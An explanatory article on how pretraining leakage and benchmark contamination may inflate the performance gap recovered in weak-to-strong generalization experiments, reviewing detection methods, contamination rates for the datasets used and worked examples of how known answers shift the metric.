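# Pretraining leakage in weak-to-strong generalization: what strong models already know before weak supervisors train them

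## What is pretraining leakage in weak-to-strong experiments?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large language model learns a task from the answers of a smaller, less accurate model and becomes more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI reported the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and proposed it as a way to study a problem that may come later, when people have to supervise AI systems that outperform them.

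Pretraining leakage is a possible flaw in that stand-in. Before any such experiment begins, the large model is pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of mostly human-written text. Some of that text contains human answers to the tasks on which researchers will later test the model. When the large model then beats its small supervisor, part of its success may come from answers it saw during pretraining.

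### Why a small model supervises a large one

In 2023, developers steered their models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and training reinforces the kind they rate highly. This method depends on people being able to tell good responses from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of intricate code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, and nobody knows how a model would generalize from such unreliable judgments.

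An experiment in which people supervise a model more capable than they are would require both such a model and a way to grade its answers. For questions that people cannot answer, there is usually no answer key. The OpenAI team therefore used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. People know the answers to the test questions, so researchers can check how well the large model did. The setup needs no human participants, gives quick results, and works with any two models and almost any task.

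Leakage is also almost built into weak-to-strong experiments, because they use tasks that people can grade. People who know a task well enough to grade it have probably written about it, and that writing is probably in the strong model's pretraining data, which covers much of the internet.

### Three training runs and one number

Each experiment starts from base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Researchers then do three fine-tuning runs, which train the models a little further on labeled examples of one task.

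The first fine-tuning run produces the weak supervisor. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, then have it predict labels for the other half. Those predictions, including the mistakes, are the weak labels. In the second run, researchers fine-tune a much larger model on only the weak labels to produce the strong student. In the third, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels to produce the strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues treat the ceiling's accuracy as a rough measure of the large model's full capability on the task.

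All three then take the same test, scored against correct labels, and one formula combines the results. It gives the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

In an invented example, the weak supervisor gets 70% of the test right, the student 81% and the ceiling 92%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 22 points and the student has closed 11 of them, so PGR is 11/22, or 50%. A student at 92% would have a PGR of 100%, while one at 65% would do worse than its supervisor and have a PGR of about −23%.

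EleutherAI, an open research group that repeated the experiment with public models, points out that a student which learned its training labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake of its supervisor, giving a PGR of zero. A positive PGR therefore depends on the student departing from the labels it is trained to match, in ways that make it more accurate.

Only accuracies go into the formula. Where the student's extra 11 points came from does not affect it.

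### What plain fine-tuning recovered

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task, using base models from the GPT-4 family that were all pretrained on the same dataset. The largest model took roughly ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

One was a collection of 22 public language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. The running example will be one of these datasets, SciQ, a set of 13,679 school science questions. Paid online workers read a paragraph from a science textbook and wrote a question about it, and other workers added three wrong answers (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017, *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*). One question is "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?", with the options alpha, beta, gamma and a fictitious "zeta" decay. The answer marked correct is alpha. The OpenAI team turned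 every dataset into yes/no questions. For multiple-choice questions, they paired the question with a single candidate answer, so the correct label is 1 for "alpha decay" and 0 for "gamma decay". They kept equal numbers of right and wrong pairs, so blind guessing scores 50%.

For chess, the model received the moves of a game up to some position and had to write the best next move. The third task, reward modeling, was to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater had preferred, using private data that OpenAI used in training ChatGPT.

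With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, PGR on the language tasks was above 20% even when a very small model supervised a vastly larger one. It rose with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% in some cases where supervisor and student were near in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. On reward modeling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. A modified training objective, the confidence loss, later raised some of the language results considerably.

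These results and the models behind them date from 2023, but the basic effect on language tasks has held up with other models. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, on an expanded version of the same collection. It found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. Every model, including the small supervisor, scored almost perfectly on four other datasets, one of which was OpenBookQA, another set of school science questions.

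### Eliciting knowledge versus teaching it

A student can outperform its only teacher if it already knows the subject. In the decay question, suppose the weak supervisor wrongly marks "gamma decay" as correct. That label can't teach the student the right answer. But the student sees thousands of weak labels, and most of them correctly mark true answers to science questions. If the student already knows the physics, it only needs to learn from these labels that its task is to pick the true answer. Burns and colleagues base their whole hope for the method on the idea that the supervisor does not have to teach the large model new abilities, only elicit those it already has.

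EleutherAI explains the same idea in terms of prior probabilities. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb than for the truth, because the flawed rules fit the labels exactly. The student still ends up closer to the truth because pretraining gave it a strong prior favoring the truth.

Weak supervision can both elicit what a strong model already knows and teach it something new. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a task has a hard component, useful across many domains, and an easier component specific to the task. The student already has the hard component from pretraining and learns the easier one from the teacher's imperfect labels. If the student trains on those labels for too long, it can lose the hard component.

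*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the student's success comes mostly from pretraining. Yao and colleagues ran the weak-to-strong experiment on saved copies of two open models from successive points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with models of about a billion parameters as supervisors. The task was to judge which chatbot responses were more helpful or more harmless. Students from early in pretraining (roughly the first 15 Pythia copies) failed to beat their supervisors. Later students succeeded, and then their performance leveled off. Most importantly, Yao and colleagues froze the large model and trained only a simple linear layer on top of it, so whatever the student used to beat its supervisor was already in the model's internal activations.

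This result does not establish what the model learned in pretraining. A copy saved later in pretraining has been trained on more human judgments about helpful and harmful talk, and it is also better at language in general. Both would help, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Pretraining is also not logically necessary for weak-to-strong generalization. Yao and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work in which the effect appears without pretraining, under particular assumptions, and argue only that pretraining is the mechanism that matters in practice for language models.

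The student is supposed to draw on what it learned earlier, so that isn't a flaw in these experiments. Leakage is a narrower worry about what kind of knowledge the student already had.

### The warning in the original paper

Burns and colleagues raised the problem themselves. They write that their pretraining data "implicitly contains supervision from humans". The large models had been trained directly on examples of people performing at human level, which may have made human-level performance artificially easy to elicit in the experiments. A future superhuman model won't have read superhuman answers, because no one will have written them. Its best knowledge might be latent, meaning that the model gained it through self-supervised learning or reinforcement learning and never saw it stated as an answer in its training data. Burns and colleagues expect latent knowledge to be harder to elicit,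 and conclude that their results could be too optimistic.

Their own example is SciQ. They think it highly likely that simple science questions like those in SciQ appeared in the pretraining data in some form, perhaps as questions on online forums or as slight rewordings, but they offer no measurement of this.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* can be specific about chess because the pretraining data was known to include chess games, filtered to players rated 1800 or higher, a strong amateur level. These games show the moves people played, while the puzzles require the best move, so the model had trained on many good games but not necessarily on the puzzle solutions.

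PGR falls across the three tasks in roughly the order of their likely leakage, but this alone is weak evidence that leakage explains the gap between the language and reward-modeling results. The language datasets are public and their subjects are widely covered online, the chess data shows skilled play but not the answers, and the preference data is private. The tasks also differ in many other ways. Chess requires writing out a move rather than making a yes/no judgment, and human raters disagree about which response is better in a way they don't about facts such as alpha decay. Burns and colleagues list the gap between the language and reward-modeling results as an open question.

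Burns et al. also compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the language tasks, which gives some evidence of how easily the models' existing knowledge could be drawn out. In prompting, the model gets instructions and perhaps a few worked examples but no further training. Prompting worked badly for small models, but for the largest, five correctly labeled examples in the prompt worked about as well on many tasks as fine-tuning on correct labels. They conjectured that leakage improves prompting results more than fine-tuning results, because a prompt works best when it resembles something the model has already read, but they left this question to future work.

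Leakage can also occur after pretraining. In a variant of the reward-modeling experiment, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to reproduce the chatbot responses, without the human preference labels. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. However, people or stronger models may have written some of those responses, which the team flags as a similar kind of leak. As a partial check on leakage in general, they ran an image experiment with students that had seen no classification labels in pretraining, and those students still outperformed their supervisor.

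### Four grades of exposure

"The model had seen the task before" can mean very different things, depending on what was in the student's pretraining data. The decay question illustrates the differences if we assume it is in the test set.

One form of leakage is **the exact item with its answer**. The pretraining text can include a copy of the SciQ file, which contains each question, its four options and the key. Anyone can download the file, so this can happen without bad faith. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one recent base model can write out 85% of the test questions in OpenBookQA, a similar dataset, word for word with their answers, while three others reproduced none. A model might also have read the question without the key, which gives away less.

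Pretraining data can contain a paraphrase of a test question. For example, a quiz site asks, "Which is the smallest hazard to living tissue: alpha, beta or gamma radiation?" and prints "alpha" underneath. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such a text a semantic duplicate, meaning that its wording differs from the test item's but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They call training on such texts soft contamination. Developers' usual filters check for shared strings of characters, so they miss most semantic duplicates. After finding semantic duplicates of programming problems, Spiesberger and colleagues ran the standard filters on them, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%.

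The strong model may already know **the task's format or training set**. In this case it has read no questions about decay, but it has read thousands of other science questions with options and answer keys, perhaps including SciQ's own training questions, and has learned how these tests work. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows how much this can raise scores. Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones at equal pretraining compute by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The newer models' lead vanished after every model was fine-tuned on the same task-relevant examples. Weak-to-strong training already does some of this leveling, because the weak labels come with questions in the test's format. Familiarity with the format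 therefore probably distorts PGR less than familiarity with the answers.

**Pretraining data can include ordinary human text that shows people doing the task well.** The model may have read the textbook behind a question. Welbl and colleagues drew their paragraphs from 28 openly licensed textbooks that are available online, and the paragraph behind the decay question states that alpha decay is the least dangerous kind. Or the model may have read a forum thread, unrelated to any test, in which someone worries about the radioactive source in a smoke detector and a physicist explains that alpha particles cannot get through skin. The overlap can be even less direct. *DCR* (2025), a paper on measuring contamination, gives the example of a test sentence about Donald Trump being the 47th US president and a training sentence about Kamala Harris losing the 2024 election. A model could infer the first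 from the second without any shared wording.

### Why leakage is wider than contamination

Benchmark contamination is the established term for test material in training data. Researchers agree that it includes exact test items but disagree about less direct overlap. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) defines it most broadly, with four levels of severity. The most severe is test data with its labels, and the mildest includes content that merely shares a topic or source with the benchmark, such as a textbook on the subject. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that practice on the task's format is neither contamination nor malpractice, though it can distort comparisons between models.

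The most useful test, from *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), is whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the model's prior access. Exact copies and paraphrases of an item both count as direct contamination because privacy would have prevented them. Source documents and familiar patterns are separate types because privacy would not have prevented either. For all of these, the paper counts prior access as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score by some means other than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

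Under that condition, seeing an exact SciQ item or a paraphrase of it in pretraining is contamination, because a model that has memorized the answer can bypass the ability being tested. Format practice is contamination only if it lets the model skip the science. Learning from a physics textbook that alpha radiation is the least dangerous is not contamination, because science students learn the same way, and the model's correct answer is good evidence that it knows some science.

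Burns and colleagues count all four grades as pretraining leakage, including reading the textbook, because their goal was different from checking whether a score reflects real ability. They were using the large model as a stand-in for a system whose abilities go beyond anything people have demonstrated. For a stand-in, it hardly matters whether the student memorized the decay question or understood the chapter. In both cases, the student had already read text in which a competent human gave the right answer, and the weak labels only had to point the student toward it.

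A clean benchmark therefore does not remove the problem. If researchers wrote new science questions and kept them offline, the student's pretraining data would not contain those questions or rewordings copied from them, but it would still contain textbooks covering the same science. To rule out leakage in the full sense, researchers would need a task that the student can do well even though its pretraining data never showed anyone doing it well, and they would also need the correct answers. Few of the tasks used to test language models meet both conditions.

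## Have strong students already seen the test datasets?

Strong students have almost certainly been trained on some of the source text for the 22 language datasets, but there is much less evidence that they were trained on the answers. For eight of the 22, developers of large models have published the share of items that overlap with their pretraining data, and these shares range from 2% to 96%. They vary partly because developers count overlap differently. An overlap can mean that the model was trained on a question together with its answer, or only on the encyclopedia article the question was based on.

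These figures don't describe the students in the original OpenAI experiments, whose pretraining data is private. The evidence about those students comes from three incomplete methods: studying related models, searching public web data, and testing what models can recite.

### Matching strings of text

The simplest method is to look for strings that appear in both a test item and the training text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read). OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), counted an item as potentially contaminated if it shared even one n-gram with any training document. For ordinary language datasets, n was between 8 and 13 words, depending on the length of the items.

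The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a different rule, in which OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from each item, picked three random 50-character strings from it, and searched the training data for them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's family of openly downloadable models. For these, Meta went back to n-grams and counted an item as contaminated if a large enough share of its tokens belonged to 8-grams that occur in the pretraining data.

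The SciQ question "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?" has seven words. GPT-3's check ignored anything under eight words, so it would have skipped the question if it appeared alone. Without spaces and punctuation, the question has 39 characters. The GPT-4 check searched for the whole string when an item was that short, so it would find a copy of the SciQ file but miss a quiz page that reworded the question, for example by asking which kind of radiation is the smallest hazard to living tissue.

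String matching also flags many items whose answers the model never saw. GPT-3's check flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension datasets, QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP. OpenAI staff inspected some of the overlaps by hand, and in each one the training data contained the source passage but not the question and answer. The check also flagged a quarter of a German-to-English translation test, mostly because the training data contained news snippets in one language without the translation.

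GPT-3's training data included 132 problems from the Winograd test, which measures whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The problems were in a different format from the one OpenAI used for testing. OpenAI had tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug left many of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

The GPT-4 check compared only the question or its context with the training data, so a match doesn't show whether the data also contained the answer.

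For Llama 3, Meta chose the contamination threshold separately for each dataset, at the value where contamination appeared to raise the models' scores the most. A figure of 96% for one dataset and 21% for another may therefore reflect different standards. On four benchmarks, including the broad knowledge test MMLU, 8-gram matching flagged so many items that Meta could not usefully compare them with the rest.

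### Searching for paraphrases

Researchers have to search by meaning to find reworded test questions. In February 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They used a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They embedded a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they took candidates from the closest 0.1% of training texts and used a second language model to judge whether solving the training text would be enough to solve the test item.

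The search covered four benchmarks. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The team found none for MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. The true rates for the programming benchmarks are probably higher, because the team searched only a small part of the pretraining data. The judge also missed up to 30% of one class of duplicates that the team had identified by hand.

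GPT-4's rule worked best of the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried on these duplicates, but it caught only 6.5% of them for CodeForces and 0.3% for MBPP. A developer can therefore report a contamination rate near zero even after training on a paraphrase of every test item.

SciQ and BoolQ may have a different rate of paraphrases. None of the four benchmarks is among the 22 in the weak-to-strong experiments, and programming exercises may be an extreme case because so many tutorials teach the same few tasks, such as flattening a nested list. Short science questions might be similar, since textbook chapters on a topic like radioactivity tend to have much the same quiz questions, but the study did not test that.

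### Testing the model when the data is private

Most developers do not release their pretraining data, so outsiders have to look for signs of exposure in the model's output. A common method is to give the model the first half of a test question and ask for the rest. If the model completes it word for word, the question may have been in its pretraining data, or the model may have worked out the ending from the first half.

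*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) avoids this ambiguity by giving the model no part of the item it might recite. The researchers showed four base models some solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the item's complete question, any options or context, and the correct answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases.

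After answering an MMLU question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next three questions of the test in order, with their options and answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it reproduced a misspelled word, "examble", from the original file. It is hard to see how a model could do either without having trained on the test file. ERNIE wrote out 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, the grade-school math test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

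Even this strict test can produce false alarms. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a pronoun test, but its items come in nearly identical pairs, so a model that has just read one item can produce the other by changing a word or two. Missed exposure is probably more common than false alarms. A model can learn from a test item without being able to write it out later, so a result of 0% does not rule out exposure.

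The order of a dataset's questions can also help show whether a model was trained on it. A dataset file lists its questions in a fixed order that usually has nothing to do with their content, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign that order no higher probability than a shuffled one. If the model assigns the published order a clearly higher probability, the file was probably in its training data. This test needs access to the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also fails if the developer shuffled the questions or if the model was trained on them one at a time from forum posts. Because it tests the whole file at once, it cannot identify which questions the model has memorized.

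### Guessing the hidden answer option

Another kind of test hides part of a question and asks the model to fill it in. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. In one test, they hid a wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the hidden one. In the other, they blanked out the longest content word in the question and asked the model to supply it. They flagged a question if the model supplied the missing word or reproduced at least half of the hidden option. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions.

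The 72.5% figure is almost certainly too high an estimate of how many questions the models had read. In the decay question, the blanked word would be "radioactive", which anyone with some school physics could guess from "What is the least dangerous ___ decay?" Reddy and Karmakar compare the models with random guesses from the whole vocabulary, which succeed about 0.002% of the time. It would be fairer to compare them with a well-read person who had never seen the test.

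It is also too easy to match half of an option. If the hidden option is "gamma decay", a model that guesses "beta decay" gets half the words right.

Exact recall of a hidden wrong option is much better evidence, because knowing the subject isn't enough to predict how a test writer worded a mistake. The average for exact recall was 14.2%, or 17% without DeepSeek-R1. That model got no exact matches on either test but half-matched 76.6% of the hidden options, by far the most of any model. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to memory of the questions that is spread out rather than verbatim. A fault in reading the model's responses seems more likely, because DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on a separate sample of MMLU questions, where random guessing would give 25%.

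Reddy and Karmakar also searched the web for each question. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its 8-grams appeared in the top five results together with the correct answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. This shows that those questions and answers are publicly available online, but not that a particular model trained on them.

### Rates for the weak-to-strong datasets

MMLU is not one of the 22 datasets either. The best figures for the 22 come from the developers' own tables in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

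| Dataset | What the model has to do | Items flagged for GPT-3 | Items flagged for Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 60% | 96% |
| MultiRC | Judge answers to a question about a passage | 59% | no figure |
| PIQA | Pick the workable way to do a practical task | 29% | 55% |
| ANLI, round 2 | Decide whether one text implies another | 18% | no figure |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense twice | 8% | no figure |
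| OpenBookQA | Answer a school science question | 6% | 21% |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation | 2% | 85% |
| Social IQa | Answer a question about a social situation | no figure | 63% |

BoolQ and MultiRC have the highest match rates for GPT-3, and both supply a passage with each question. BoolQ's passages come from Wikipedia, which is in the pretraining data of nearly every large language model. OpenAI warns that its method produces many false positives for datasets with background text from the web. So most of the BoolQ matches are probably passages without the questions, as they were for SQuAD2 and DROP. Neither developer reports how many BoolQ answers were in its pretraining data.

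The share of HellaSwag items flagged as contaminated varies widely between models. OpenAI flagged 152 of the 10,042 items (1.5%) for GPT-3, and Meta flagged 848 (8.4%) for Llama 2. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found 8.3% with an independent search limited to 2017–2020. A year later, Meta reported 85% for Llama 3.

Training datasets grew in those years, so some of the increase may be real. But the rules for counting contamination also changed. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tried minimum match lengths from 10 to 50 and reported results for the longest one at which contamination still seemed to raise scores on the dataset. For Llama 3, it used 8-grams and a threshold fitted to the dataset. The published numbers aren't enough to separate the two effects. None of the four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* wrote out a complete HellaSwag item.

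PIQA has the best evidence on whether answers leaked. Each item gives a practical goal and two possible solutions. GPT-3 could not have trained on the test file, because PIQA's creators released it after OpenAI had assembled the training data, and they kept the test answers hidden. But the training data did contain some of the web pages that crowd workers had used to write the items, which shows that a model can train on a test's source material before the test exists.

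Google's *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) flagged 942 of 1,838 PIQA items (51%) for overlap with the pretraining data, but both the goal and the solution overlapped in only 93 of them. Even those 93 are uncertain, since the goal and the solution might have appeared in different documents. If the same pattern held for Llama 3, its 55% would shrink to about 5% of items with both parts in the data. This estimate is rough because Google and Meta used different data and matching rules.

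OpenBookQA is the only one of the 22 datasets for which there is direct evidence that a model memorized most of the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 85% of the test with its answers, although the contamination rates for GPT-3 and Llama 3 are low, at 6% and 21%. A contamination rate published for one model is therefore weak evidence of how another model's developer handled the same dataset. If ERNIE were the strong student in a weak-to-strong experiment on OpenBookQA, it would have memorized most of the answers before the weak supervisor trained it.

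The only figure for Social IQa is Meta's, and it does not separate questions from answers. The ANLI and WiC figures come only from GPT-3's data, which is more than six years old.

A few more datasets appear in public web collections, but without useful percentages. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports from 23 contributors about which benchmarks appear in which training data. Its database has entries for PAWS (a paraphrase-detection test), GLUE and SuperGLUE in four large collections of mostly web text: C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama v2. GLUE and SuperGLUE are bundles of language tests that between them include CoLA, SST-2, MultiRC and WiC. The database also has an entry for MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, in RedPajama v2.

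The database counts any overlap above 0%, so an entry may represent thousands of items or a handful. It also mixes results from different detection methods, and Sainz and colleagues warn that these are hard to compare.

The remaining ten datasets are SciQ, the four parts of the ETHICS collection, CosmosQA, DREAM, QuAIL, QuaRTz and a set of Twitter messages labeled by sentiment. The developers' tables discussed here have no figures for them, and the database does not list them under any of the training collections. SciQ, which Burns and colleagues chose as their example of likely leakage, therefore has no measured rate. Their suspicion is still reasonable, because SciQ's file is public and the textbooks behind it are online, just like the sources behind the datasets that developers did check.

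### Labeled training data mixed in on purpose

Most of these datasets have a training portion with public answers, and a developer may deliberately add it to pretraining. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI mixed part of the MATH and GSM8K training sets into GPT-4's pretraining data to improve its mathematical reasoning. They made up a tiny fraction of the training data, and OpenAI checked that the GSM8K test questions were not included. A model trained this way has been trained on questions from the same source as the test, even though it has not seen the test itself.

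Instruction collections could do the same for many datasets at once. They rewrite existing datasets as instructions with correct responses to teach models to follow requests. Burns and colleagues used the formatting of one such collection, FLAN, for some of their 22 tasks. If a student's developer had added FLAN to the pretraining data, the student could have seen thousands of correctly answered training examples in the wording the experiment later used. It would still count as a base model because it had not gone through a separate stage of instruction training.

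OpenAI describes mixing in only the two math datasets. It has not published a full list of GPT-4's pretraining data, so outsiders cannot check whether the data included FLAN or a similar collection.

Public data shows that such collections can also contain test items. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in a dataset for Olmo 3's later training. The Olmo team had filtered its data for contamination and used ZebraLogic to report the model's abilities, and has since fixed the error. This data came after pretraining, so it would not have affected an Olmo base model used as a student.

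### The chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data

Burns and colleagues report that the pretraining data included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, so this exposure does not have to be inferred. The games were in Portable Game Notation, a standard format that lists the moves in order.

The test used puzzles from the chess site Lichess, in which the model has to find the best next move from a given position. To match the pretraining format, the team wrote each puzzle as the full list of moves that led to the position. The student therefore saw text that looked just like a pretraining game cut off partway through. In pretraining, the text would have continued with the move a good player made.

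A good player's move is often the best move, especially in an easy position. Burns and colleagues show one puzzle rated 695 and another rated 2253, where a higher rating means a harder puzzle. A player rated 1800 would usually solve the first and often miss the second. The games therefore probably revealed more about easy puzzles than about hard ones, though the paper does not break down its weak-to-strong results in a way that would test this.

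Some of the puzzles might also come from games that were in the pretraining data. If so, the student would have read the exact position and the move that followed. Burns and colleagues give no figure for this overlap, but they report that the models could solve many puzzles when prompted, without further training, and they connect this to the games in the pretraining data.

### What is known about each student's data

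For the language tasks, the GPT-4 report is the closest evidence on the original students, because Burns and colleagues used models with the same pretraining dataset as GPT-4. The report's table of academic benchmarks includes only one of the 22 datasets, HellaSwag. OpenAI masked HellaSwag's public validation set during training, so the students should not have learned from exact copies of those items. But masking would not remove the web pages the items came from, or paraphrases on other sites.

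OpenAI found low rates for some other benchmarks, such as about 0.6% for MMLU and 3.4% for a set of school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI. These figures come from the 50-character rule, so they provide almost no information about paraphrases.

Sainz and colleagues' database also has entries for GPT-4 itself, including GLUE, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. The HellaSwag entry seems to conflict with OpenAI's account. The masking may have been incomplete, or the model may have passed a memory test by guessing well. Because the data is private, there is no way to tell which happened.

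The evidence on the original students is indirect. Their pretraining data very likely included source passages for several of the datasets, since GPT-3's did and public web collections contain a lot of the same material. It probably also included some questions with their answers, but only OpenAI could establish how many and for which datasets.

More is known about the models used in later experiments. EleutherAI's strong student was Llama 3 8B, so Meta's table describes that student's own pretraining data. Meta had already flagged most of the items in some of the tests EleutherAI used, such as BoolQ and HellaSwag, as matching that data. But Meta has not released the data, so outsiders can't check how many of those matches included the answer. They also can't search the training data of the small supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, because its developer, Alibaba, has kept it private too.

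Yao and colleagues tested more open students, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B. Pythia's training data is the Pile, and OLMo's developers published its training data, so anyone can search both for test items. But Yao and colleagues used these models to judge whether chatbot responses were helpful or harmless, and the contamination reports for PIQA and PAWS don't directly apply to that task. If researchers tested a similarly open student on the 22 language datasets, they could search its training data for every test question and its answer.

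## How can known answers change the performance gap recovered?

Leaked answers raise PGR if the student keeps giving the answers it already knew, but they can lower it if training on weak labels leads the student to repeat its supervisor's mistakes on those questions. Leakage also raises the strong ceiling, which widens the gap the student has to close. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how these effects combine.

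### Dividing the gap between leaked and unleaked items

Suppose a share m of the test items, with their answers, appeared in the student's pretraining data. None appeared in the supervisor's, and its accuracy is w on both leaked and unleaked items. The strong ceiling gets every leaked item right, because training on correct labels brings out the memorized answers. Its accuracy on unleaked items is c.

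The student closes a fraction q of the gap on leaked items and a fraction p on unleaked ones. Its accuracy is therefore w + q(1 − w) on leaked items and w + p(c − w) on the rest. PGR for the whole test is the student's total gain over the supervisor divided by the total gap:

PGR = [m·q(1 − w) + (1 − m)·p(c − w)] / [m(1 − w) + (1 − m)(c − w)]

In the denominator, m(1 − w) is the part of the gap that comes from leaked items. If λ is that part as a share of the whole gap, then

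λ = m(1 − w) / [m(1 − w) + (1 − m)(c − w)]

and PGR becomes a weighted average of the two recovery rates:

PGR = λq + (1 − λ)p

If the leaked items are otherwise like the rest, a test without leakage would have given a PGR of p. Leakage therefore raises PGR when q is greater than p and lowers it when q is smaller. If the two are equal, leakage makes the student more accurate but leaves PGR unchanged.

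Leaked items also count for more than their share of all items. As long as the ceiling model gets some unleaked items wrong, the gap per item is wider on leaked items, so λ is larger than m.

### Four results from one test

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, of which 300 leaked (m = 0.3). The supervisor gets 60% right (w = 0.6), the ceiling gets 80% of the unleaked questions right (c = 0.8), and the student recovers 20% of the gap on the unleaked questions (p = 0.2).

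| Case | Supervisor correct | Student correct | Ceiling correct | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaked items | 600 | 640 | 800 | 20% |
| Student gives every leaked answer (q = 1) | 600 | 748 | 860 | 57% |
| Student recovers nothing on leaked items (q = 0) | 600 | 628 | 860 | 11% |
| Supervisor also saw the leaked items and gets 90% of them right (q = 1) | 690 | 748 | 860 | 34% |

When the student gives every leaked answer, PGR nearly triples, although the student is no better at questions it hadn't seen. The leaked items make up 30% of the test but account for 46% of the gap. With only 50 leaked items, PGR would still rise from 20% to 28%.

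The distortion is worse on hard tasks. If the ceiling got only 65% of the unleaked items right, it would barely beat the supervisor on them, and most of the gap would come from leaked items. PGR would be 82%, even though the student would still recover only 20% of the gap on unleaked items.

The 11% case is less intuitive, because PGR falls even though the student has read the answers. But PGR can fall even if leakage has no effect on the student. Suppose the student gets 640 items right, as it would without leakage, but leakage raises the ceiling, which is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, to 860. PGR drops from 20% to 15%, because the student has closed the same 40 items of a wider gap.

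The student in the last row is as accurate as the one with a PGR of 57%. Its PGR is lower only because the supervisor knows many of the same answers. If the supervisor knew all of them, the leaked items would contribute nothing to the gap and PGR would return to 20%. Leakage therefore distorts PGR only to the extent that the student knows answers its supervisor doesn't.

This last case is probably the closest to the original experiments. Burns and colleagues used supervisors and students that shared a pretraining dataset, so both were trained on the same leaked material, though a small model probably retains less of it.

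Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that across 12 pairs of open models, students gained more from weak labels on tasks where their initial answers differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

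### Why leaked answers may survive training

The student trains on weak labels only for questions outside the test set, so a wrong label can damage a leaked answer only indirectly. The student would have to learn a general tendency from the supervisor, such as accepting any answer that sounds technical, and then accept "gamma decay" on a test question even though it has memorized the correct answer, alpha.

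Training is also short. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues made at most two passes over the weak labels, and ended training earlier if the student's agreement with held-out weak labels stopped improving. That may be enough to show the student its task but not to teach it the supervisor's errors.

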